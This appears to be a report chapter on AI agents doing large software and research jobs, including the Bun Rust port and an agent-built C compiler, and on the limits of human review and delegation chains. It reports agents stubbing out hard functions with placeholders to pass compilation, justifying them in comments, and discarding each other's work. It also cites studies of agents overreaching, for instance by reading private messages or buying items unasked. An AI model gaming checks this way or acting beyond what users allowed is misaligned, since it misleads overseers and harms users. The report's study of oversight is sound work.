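Each SWE-bench task asks for one change to an existing program. Since early 2026, a few people have handed AI agents much larger jobs. The best documented is the May 2026 rewrite of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Bun also installs software packages, combines source files and runs tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that it is downloaded more than 22 million times a month.

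Sumner created Bun and directed the rewrite. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner's account therefore also advertises his employer's product, but the code is public and outsiders have checked some of his claims.

### Eleven days of porting

Sumner wrote the original in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must themselves release memory that a program no longer needs. Mistakes in doing this made Bun leak memory and sometimes crash, and the team had to keep fixing them one at a time. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust, during which they could not fix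 or add anything else.

Before any agent started, he decided to port everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code that may never be removed. He also decided to keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible and leave improvements for later. The close match made the result much easier to check, since anyone could compare an old file with its replacement to see whether they did the same thing.

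Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a porting guide. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes a 600-line file of instructions, including a rule that banned several popular Rust libraries because Bun handles its own input and output.

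A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Rust requires this information, and the Zig code did not state it. Agents traced every field of every data structure through the code and proposed how long its data had to last, and two more agents looked for faults in each proposal. After another round of AI review, Sumner read the result. Workers with separate contexts easily make conflicting assumptions, as the charity's workers did about the married couple, so these documents gave every agent the same assumptions.

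The trial run covered three of the 1,448 Zig files. One agent wrote each new file, two reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. Nearly all the later work followed the same pattern, in about 50 workflows, which are loops that Claude Code runs with many agents:

```
for each task in the queue:
    change = implementer(task, guides, original code)
    faults = reviewer_1(change) + reviewer_2(change)
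    commit fixer(change, faults)
if the same fault keeps appearing:
    the engineer has the loop's instructions changed
```

The reviewers worked in separate contexts, without the implementer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, an agent wrote Rust code that passed a block of memory to a library but would have released the block before the library used it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

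When Sumner started the loop on all 1,448 files, the agents began to interfere with each other within about two minutes. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran version-control commands that set aside or discarded every uncommitted change in it, including other agents' work. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands in the instructions. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so he then settled on four copies with 16 agents in each. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

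Sumner wanted the Rust code split into about 100 units so that it would compile faster, but many of the parts had circular dependencies. After agents removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Each error belonged to a particular file, so the list served as a set of subtasks. To keep the agents from interfering with each other, the workflow ran the compiler only at the start, saved the errors for each unit and divided them among the agents.

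The instruction at this stage was to get all the units to compile. Some agents replaced difficult functions with placeholders that compiled but didn't do the work, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within a few hours. But at least one placeholder survived and later caused failures in real projects.

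The next step was testing the new version. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the old version and the new one. On Debian Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. Agents first got basic commands to work, then ran about 100 test files at a time and fixed whatever failed. Some tests write gigabytes to disk or use up all the machine's network connections. Sumner limited the memory and processing power the tests could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

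When the team's shared test servers first ran the whole suite, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and after another day and a half everything passed on Linux, though Windows took longer. Once the suite had passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the code on 14 May.

The merge added 1,009,272 lines. At Anthropic's public prices, the model use up to that point would have cost about $165,000, not counting Sumner's time or the years of work that went into the tests. The agents read about 113 tokens for every one they wrote, because each call must include the relevant code and instructions again.

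The 11 days are counted from 3 May, but heise's *AI Porting* reports that the code branch appeared at the end of April, so some of the preparation may have come earlier. On 5 May, Sumner was still telling critics that he would very probably throw all the code away.

### What the engineer did

| Stage | What the agents did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Nothing yet | Chose a complete port that stayed close to the original |
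| Guides | Wrote up the rules, traced how long data must last, reviewed both documents | Discussed the rules for three hours, asked for the memory analysis, read the result |
| Trial run | Ported and reviewed three files | Kept the first attempt small |
| Full port | Ported the other files in parallel | Stopped the agents from discarding each other's work, divided them among four copies |
| Compiler errors | Fixed about 16,000 errors | Chose the division into units, tightened the review rules against workarounds |
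| Tests | Repaired failures, platform by platform | Isolated the heaviest tests, watched the output, had faulty loops changed |
| Merge | Cleaned up code | Confirmed that the tests ran, tried the program, decided to merge |

Sumner contrasts his method with leaving an AI to work from the prompt "Rewrite Bun in Rust. Don't make any mistakes." Of the five jobs in any piece of work, he set the goal and did most of the high-level decomposition. The acceptance criteria came mainly from the existing tests and the original code. Agents did nearly all the execution and most of the checking, while he spent most of the 11 days reading their output for signs that a loop was going wrong.

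When Sumner found a fault, he usually had Claude change the instructions that had produced it rather than correcting the code by hand. With hundreds of files still to come, one such change could prevent many repetitions of the same mistake. This approach required someone who could recognise a bad pattern in the code, and he had written the first version of Bun.

### Was the checking good enough?

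Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley is not a neutral critic. He created Zig, and his relations with the Bun team had broken down. The Zig project also bans contributions written with language models (Willison, 2026). Kelley concedes, however, that Sumner did something Kelley hadn't thought the technology could do.

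His question has a partial answer, because a port's tests only need to show that the new program behaves like the old one, not that it has no bugs. The old suite was good evidence of matching behavior, but only for the behavior it tested. Bugs had already gone unnoticed once in the untested parts.

Sumner's post appeared the day before Kelley's and describes more review than Kelley allows for. Sumner checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions and enforcing the guides, and he read a lot of the code himself with the Zig and Rust side by side. But he can't have read it all before the merge, since that would have meant reading about 92,000 lines a day. For much of the code, the only reviewers were AIs running on the same model as the implementers, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

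By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which is where side-by-side reading helps least. For example, one assertion in Bun, a check that something is true while the program runs, also added a file to the list that lets a web page update while a developer edits it. Zig runs that code in every build, but the Rust port used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, the ones people would use. The feature therefore worked in debug builds but failed in certain cases in release builds.

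The leftover placeholder caused another regression. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64, instead of the original 2,048, and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The AI reviewers had either missed the comment or accepted it, and the tests evidently didn't use enough files to expose the problem.

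Another objection is that the port may not have achieved its purpose of making Bun safer. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", and the compiler doesn't guarantee that these blocks use memory correctly. In July about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. Sumner replies that 78% of the blocks are a single line, usually a call to a C library or a pointer from C++ code, and that Bun will always need some of them because it includes large C and C++ libraries. He expects the number to fall as the team rewrites code that still imitates the Zig. Rust makes the risky lines easy to find, but even a small unsafe block can damage memory that the rest of the program uses.

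The team kept checking the code after the merge. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a changelog for the week of 11–17 May, reports patches for 36 security issues that an attacker could have reached, along with work on Miri, a tool that looks for illegal memory use in Rust code. Some of these issues may have been carried over from the Zig version. By July the team had also finished 11 rounds of AI security review and was continuously testing Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) with generated input. The first 100 billion test runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

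### How Bun has done since

Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version.

Prisma, a company outside Anthropic that hosts applications written in TypeScript, provides better evidence that the Rust version works. Prisma had trouble with memory leaks and with database connections that didn't recover after it paused and resumed a virtual machine. When it tested the Rust version, these failures no longer occurred. It then launched its service on the Rust version, and the service left its trial phase in August.

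The first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the announcement, claims more than 2,900 fixes and up to 35% lower memory use. Those figures cover all changes since version 1.3.0, including some unrelated to Rust, such as a new way of allocating memory. Sumner's test of a known memory leak gives a more direct comparison. After 2,000 builds of the same small project, the last Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB.

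Kelley argues that some of the other improvements had little to do with the new language. Zig also supports the optimisation that Sumner credits for Bun's 2–5% gain in speed, and much of the work that made Bun smaller was also possible in the Zig code. This weakens the case that Bun needed Rust, but it doesn't count against the agents' translation.

*Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed on 4 September with 202 more fixes. Version 1.4.2 then repaired two regressions. According to Bun's release notes, one of them came from 1.4.1, so it arose in later development rather than in the port. Neither version's release notes include a count of faults left over from the port. So far the rewrite looks like a success with a modest number of known mistakes. Unknown mistakes, especially any that affect security, are harder to judge after so short a time.

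### A compiler without an original to copy

Bun's agents had a working program to translate, but agents at Anthropic had built one from scratch in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes giving 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler was for C, an old and widely used programming language. The agents worked in parallel on shared code, without active human intervention.

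After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model use, the agents had produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) adds that it could build many other open-source programs. That is about 20 cents a line, compared with 16 cents for Bun, though the projects used different models and lines of code are a crude measure of work.

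Carlini designed the environment that let the agents tell whether they were making progress, though he didn't write the compiler or direct each step. According to *Link* (2026), a summary of his post, this environment included the tests, the feedback and the software that kept the agents running. A new C compiler is unusually easy to test because other C compilers and millions of lines of working C already exist. If a compiler compiles a database program such as SQLite or Postgres incorrectly, the error will often show when the program runs.

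The compiler had defects that Carlini tried and failed to fix. For example, it lacked support for 16-bit x86 code, an old format for Intel-type processors. So a C compiler that can build Linux can still be incomplete and not ready to replace the compilers people use now.

Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Lattner concluded that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important. Sumner's experience fits this, since he spent most of his effort choosing an approach and watching for departures from it.

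### Research without an answer key

The goals of both projects could largely be written as tests. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried agents on goals that can't be. They took the central research questions from two high-quality papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. Agents that hadn't seen the papers' answers got six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate each question. The papers' authors then graded the results.

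Kirgis and colleagues designed this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, to avoid the faults of two common alternatives. Automatically scored benchmarks leave out open-ended research. Blind peer review sends AI-written papers to overworked reviewers, whose verdicts depend heavily on chance. A paper's own authors know its research question far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results because the agents had not made substantial progress towards answering either research question. An agent can code an experiment, run it and get numbers from it without having chosen an experiment that would answer the question. A check that the code ran properly would still pass, much as every check passed for the two Susan Clarks.

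Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may prefer answers that resemble their own. Bun also differed from the research projects in ways other than having tests. Sumner used a stronger model than Claude Opus 4.8, which the agents in the main research runs used, and he corrected his agents for 11 days while the research agents worked alone. Repeating one case study with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results, so the findings are less likely to be due to a peculiarity of one model. An expert who stopped unpromising experiments early might have obtained better research from the same agents, but would have had to judge which experiments were worth continuing without a test suite.

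### What the laboratories report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on its R&D Automation Index that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic says it used its own models to rate the work. If those models overrate Claude's contribution, the 26% figure would be too high, though a constant bias would not easily explain such a steep rise.

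In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention.

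That last figure counts only tasks that succeeded. If half of all attempts had succeeded, fewer than a quarter of all attempts would have succeeded without help. The definition also covers only well-defined tasks, for which somebody has already chosen the question and probably knows what an answer would look like. Much of what Kirgis and colleagues asked of their agents falls outside that definition, so their results and OpenAI's announcement can both be accurate.

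### What the successes had in common

The Bun and C compiler projects both had external checks that could reject bad work, and these existed, at least in large part, before the agents began. Bun had its tests and its original code. The C compiler had a well-understood language and large programs to build. Agents could therefore find out within minutes or hours that an attempt had failed. The research agents could find out whether their code ran, but not whether their work answered the question.

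Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, rejects the complaint that the Bun port is less impressive because the agents could compare their work with an "oracle", a source of right answers. He argues that if someone can build a verification system and give proper direction, AI can keep refining a complex program until it works. That is probably too optimistic as a general rule, since the 19 regressions got past a very large test suite and building the verification can be the hardest part of a job. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer whom Gergely quotes, makes the narrower claim that Fable is at its best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

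Gergely adds that a project like Bun's needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot on a model before knowing whether the attempt will work. Someone who abandons such an attempt after spending $50,000 has less reason to write about it than someone who succeeds, so published successes probably look more typical than they are. Sumner was ready to throw his port away, and if he had, there might have been no detailed account of it.

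A port is also a favourable case because its goal changes little. The agents had to preserve what Bun did, and Sumner put off most decisions about what it should do differently. The agents that built the C compiler had more to design, but the C language already defined what a correct program should do. Neither project required the agents to find out what users wanted.

The charity's existing reference is the set of receipts it sent last year. Before the manager lets the agent touch this year's records, she could give it last year's gifts and bank statements, have it produce receipts, and compare all of them with the ones the charity sent. Each difference would be either a mistake by the agent or an old mistake that she would want to know about. A wrong merge like that of the two Susan Clarks would show up at once if last year's receipts had kept the two donors apart. If there was no dinner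 last year, the trial couldn't test the rule for dinner tickets, so she would still need to check those receipts separately.

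## Can people check the work as fast as it arrives?

Checking the dinner receipts separately takes the finance manager's own time, and agents can produce work much faster than she can read it. If ten agents each give one reviewer an hour's reading every hour, she can read only a tenth of it. If she catches 80% of the defects in what she reads, she catches 8% of all the defects. By the checker formula, that raises a step's reliability from 95% to only 95.4%.

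She could instead skim everything, which would work better if she still noticed more than 8% of the defects. But she would probably notice the conspicuous ones and miss a receipt for the wrong Susan Clark, because it looks like any other receipt.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of who writes code and who reviews it. Developers submit each proposed change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026.

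In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so AI may not explain the whole rise. The study's main estimate of the gain associated with AI use is a factor of 1.46.

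The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code each reviewer had to read probably more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
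| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the records don't show how much attention each change received. Among changes that did get written comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merge before the increase. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers, who did not get faster.

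The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence that the code is as good as before. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once approval has become easier, and a team can repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. At the April 2026 level of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the data can't show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Neither the merge rate nor the revert share captures outages or code that has become harder to maintain.

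Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than pull requests from people, though all five agents' work merged faster.

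In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that human code review had become a bottleneck at the company. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing takes 80% of the time and review takes 20%, even instantaneous writing makes the job only five times faster.

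### How users supervise agents

Claude Code asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work Claude does between a prompt and its next stop.)

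Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newcomers approve each action while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision, because experienced users may give the agent longer jobs, which leave more time for an interruption. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories.

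In its June study of expertise, Anthropic found that one prompt produced about 600 words of output in typical novice sessions and 3,200 in expert ones. At 250 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes to read everything that followed a single prompt. The study doesn't update the approval or interruption figures.

Human involvement also declines as the work gets harder. Among customers who build their own software on Claude, the February study found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can only ask about what it recognises as uncertain, so it won't ask whether the two Susan Clarks are the same person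 if it is confident that they are.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers and describes four kinds of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the result afterwards. Agents' code could be hard to review, so some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

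### One person, several agents

Span of control is the number of people, or agents, that one person can properly supervise. It depends on how long each agent works unattended and how much attention it then needs. If an agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of checking, one person can keep four agents busy. If proper checking takes 30 minutes, that person can keep only two busy. If a faster agent finishes the same work in 10 minutes but checking still takes 30, a second agent will spend much of its time waiting.

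No experiment seems to have varied the number of language-model agents per person yet, so the evidence comes from other kinds of automation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers people's workload, but also weakens their grasp of the situation and makes recovery worse when the automation fails. Someone who comfortably supervises ten agents on an ordinary day may therefore struggle to take over when one fails.

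In tests of *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for running several coding agents at once, six participants compared the work to managing people. The paper suggests teaching people to set checkpoints, divide their attention and recognise when to step in. It also warns that the comparison has limits, since human teams rely on relationships and mutual accountability.

### Plausible work and repeated prompts

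Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) tested how well 36 people oversaw a coding agent during Python programming tasks. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks.

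Participants readily identified faulty work when they could see a failure, but they often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. These results show that a reviewer's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether the review worked. The study doesn't isolate the effect of automation bias, because it didn't include code from a human colleague, in which people might miss the same defects.

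In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person described checking the system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing well. Another started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A run of good results may therefore make people less likely to catch a later mistake.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names it as a problem and reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. That percentage alone doesn't prove fatigue, because an attentive user would also accept 93% if 93% of the actions were sensible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

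*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on approvals with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and asked about the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

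| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model screens actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Person writes standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who saw the most prompts approved the fewest unrequested actions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fatigue explained these results. But a session of about 11 minutes is probably too short for fatigue to build up, so the experiment mainly shows that people approve many unrequested actions even when they aren't tired. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Its approval rate may also look high because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, and Yan added some of its members later without random assignment.

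The wording of approval prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

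*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of a tiring reviewer that sending more actions to a person for approval can make a system less safe, because each request uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a more dangerous one. The paper doesn't test this claim on people, but if it holds, designers have to choose which actions to send.

### Using limited attention well

A reviewer who can read only a tenth of the work can choose which tenth. If the riskiest tenth contains half the defects and she still catches 80% of the defects in what she reads, she stops 40% of all defects, compared with 8% if she reads a random tenth. Her ranking of the risks may be wrong, so she should also read a few random items from the rest. For the charity, she should start with the merged records and the dinner guests' receipts.

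An AI reviewer can read every change. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source software changes, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. In its top five comments on each change, the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified 47.7% five months earlier.

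Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. The second figure is the most useful for deciding whether to drop human review. On 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Reviewers sometimes believed misleading descriptions of a change. Yang and colleagues also found AI reviewers less effective on large, mixed changes, and they advise scaling both human and automated review to a change's complexity.

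Giving a human reviewer the AI's comments may not help much. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

AI systems can also screen actions before they happen. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether Claude Code may proceed. The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise approve everything automatically, but not as a replacement for careful review where the stakes are high.

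People can then measure what the AI reviewer misses by checking a random sample of the items it approved. If someone reads 300 of these items and finds no defects, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all approved items are defective, provided she catches every defect in the sample. If she catches only 80% of defects, the limit rises to about 1.25%, which could mean 150 wrong receipts out of 12,000. These human checks are especially valuable when the AI reviewers use the same model as the implementer, as Bun's did.

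Checking plans and acceptance criteria takes less reading than checking outputs, and a correction there can prevent hundreds of errors. The charity's plan has ten lines, and the manager can ask what wrong result would pass each check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise while the agent works. But an agent can carry out a good plan badly, so the manager still needs to read some receipts.

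All these remedies require someone to set aside time for them. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as writing capacity, with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. A company can enforce this plan by running only as many agents as its reviewers can keep up with, though this slows the work somewhat. The charity's manager could have the agent finish a week before the deadline. If she instead approves 12,000 receipts in the last hour, she may take the blame for errors she had no real chance to catch.

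### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer with enough time still needs to know what good work looks like. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge argued that people who only supervise may lose this knowledge. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automating routine work turns people into supervisors but gives them less of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. The cases that reach them are also likely to be the difficult ones.

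One interviewee said that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." That is one person's impression, and the 36-person experiment didn't measure changes in skill over time. To measure them, researchers would have to compare people who only review with people who keep doing the work, and later test both groups without AI.

Anthropic's June data suggest why such a loss would matter. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still ended in a success that could be confirmed from the records, compared with 4% of those with novices. Claude inferred the users' expertise from the same sessions, so the two measures aren't fully independent. The data also don't show that experts lose their expertise by delegating.

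The charity's manager knew to ask about dinner tickets because she had worked through the mismatches herself. A successor who had only approved finished receipts might not know that the meal's value has to be subtracted from the ticket price. Either of them could prepare 20 receipts by hand each year, including some for dinner guests and merged records, before looking at the agent's versions. This would keep her in practice, and her totals would be an independent check on the agent's.

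## What happens when the AI system delegates further?

The manager uses her 20 handmade receipts to test an agent she chose herself. That agent may hand parts of the job to other agents, including some run by other companies, and those may do the same. This creates a delegation chain, in which a person instructs agent A, A instructs agent B, and B instructs agent C.

Suppose the charity's agent, A, hires a mailing company's agent, B, to email the finished receipts. B hands the donor list to C, an agent run by a data-cleaning service.

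| Hand-over | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Manager to A | Get correct receipts to every donor by 15 January. Each receipt is for one taxpayer. Never merge two people because they share a surname and an address. |
| A to B | Email these 12,000 receipts by 15 January. |
| B to C | Remove the duplicates from this mailing list. |

C finds 300 married couples and keeps one email address for each, so 300 donors never get their receipts. A had followed the merging rule when it made the receipts, so it did not repeat the rule to a company that only had to send them.

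These small losses add up. If each hand-over between agents has an independent 10% chance of dropping each fact in the manager's instructions, all four facts reach C only 43% of the time. A could pass on the full instructions, but they may contain information that outside companies shouldn't have, and C would still have to work out which parts matter to it.

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. They argue that current AI systems comply with any request that doesn't break a firm rule, so a misunderstanding can pass down a chain unchallenged. They want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. For example, C could have asked whether the list was for a newsletter or for tax documents. Some harms are also visible only to someone who sees several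 subtasks together.

### Why the manager cannot inspect C

The charity has an arrangement with the mailing company, and the mailing company has one with the data-cleaning service, but the charity has no right to see the data-cleaning service's work. Tomašev and colleagues add that an intermediary may not want to reveal its supplier to its client, and that privacy rules may differ from one link in the chain to the next.

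Agents from different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol, or shared set of message rules, that Google introduced in 2025. One principle in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is "opaque execution", meaning that agents can work together without sharing their internal reasoning, plans or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an A2A task has an identifier, a second identifier for its context, a state, a history and the results. The agent that delegates a task can therefore find out that the other agent has finished and what it delivered, but the other agent doesn't have to show how it did the work.

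### Permissions that shrink at each hand-over

Kolt (2025) asks in *Governing AI Agents* whether an AI agent may delegate to other agents. The manager can forbid it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that, if she allows it, each agent should pass on only the part of its authority that the next subtask needs. A may read the whole donor database. B would get the finished receipts, names and addresses, and could only send those receipts. C would get only the list, and could mark possible duplicates but not delete them. An attacker who took control of C still couldn't read the gift records.

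This works only if each party can verify the others' authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three digital tokens, which are signed records that software can check. One identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and the third, which the person signs, states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for granting apps access and for logging in. With these tokens, the mailing company could confirm that A was acting for the finance manager and had her permission to order the mailing until 15 January.

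The manager would write her limits in ordinary language, and a language model would translate them into exact rules. Once she approved the rules, conventional software would enforce them. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too unreliable to use alone, because an agent can misread a phrase like "sensitive data". When one agent hands work to another, the second replies with its own exact version of the limits for the first agent or the person to approve. B might reply that it will read names and email addresses but no gift amounts, which would expose a misunderstanding before work starts. However, the person approving the rules can miss a mistake in the translation, and the charity would depend on the mailing company to enforce the rules. South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work.

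*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a working prototype for whole chains of delegation. Each agent adds a block to a token, and nobody can remove the restrictions in earlier blocks. In Prakash's own tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Each hand-over adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond, so computing overhead doesn't seem to be what prevents wider use.

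Products already let people limit permissions for a single hand-over, but the common protocols don't carry those limits down a chain of agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, can use OAuth to control access. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that MCP has no ready way to handle authority that passes from a person through one agent to another, or to revoke it along the chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that neither MCP nor A2A passes on the delegator's authority or the limits of people's consent to the use of their data. Prakash reports that a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, found none that even checked who was calling.

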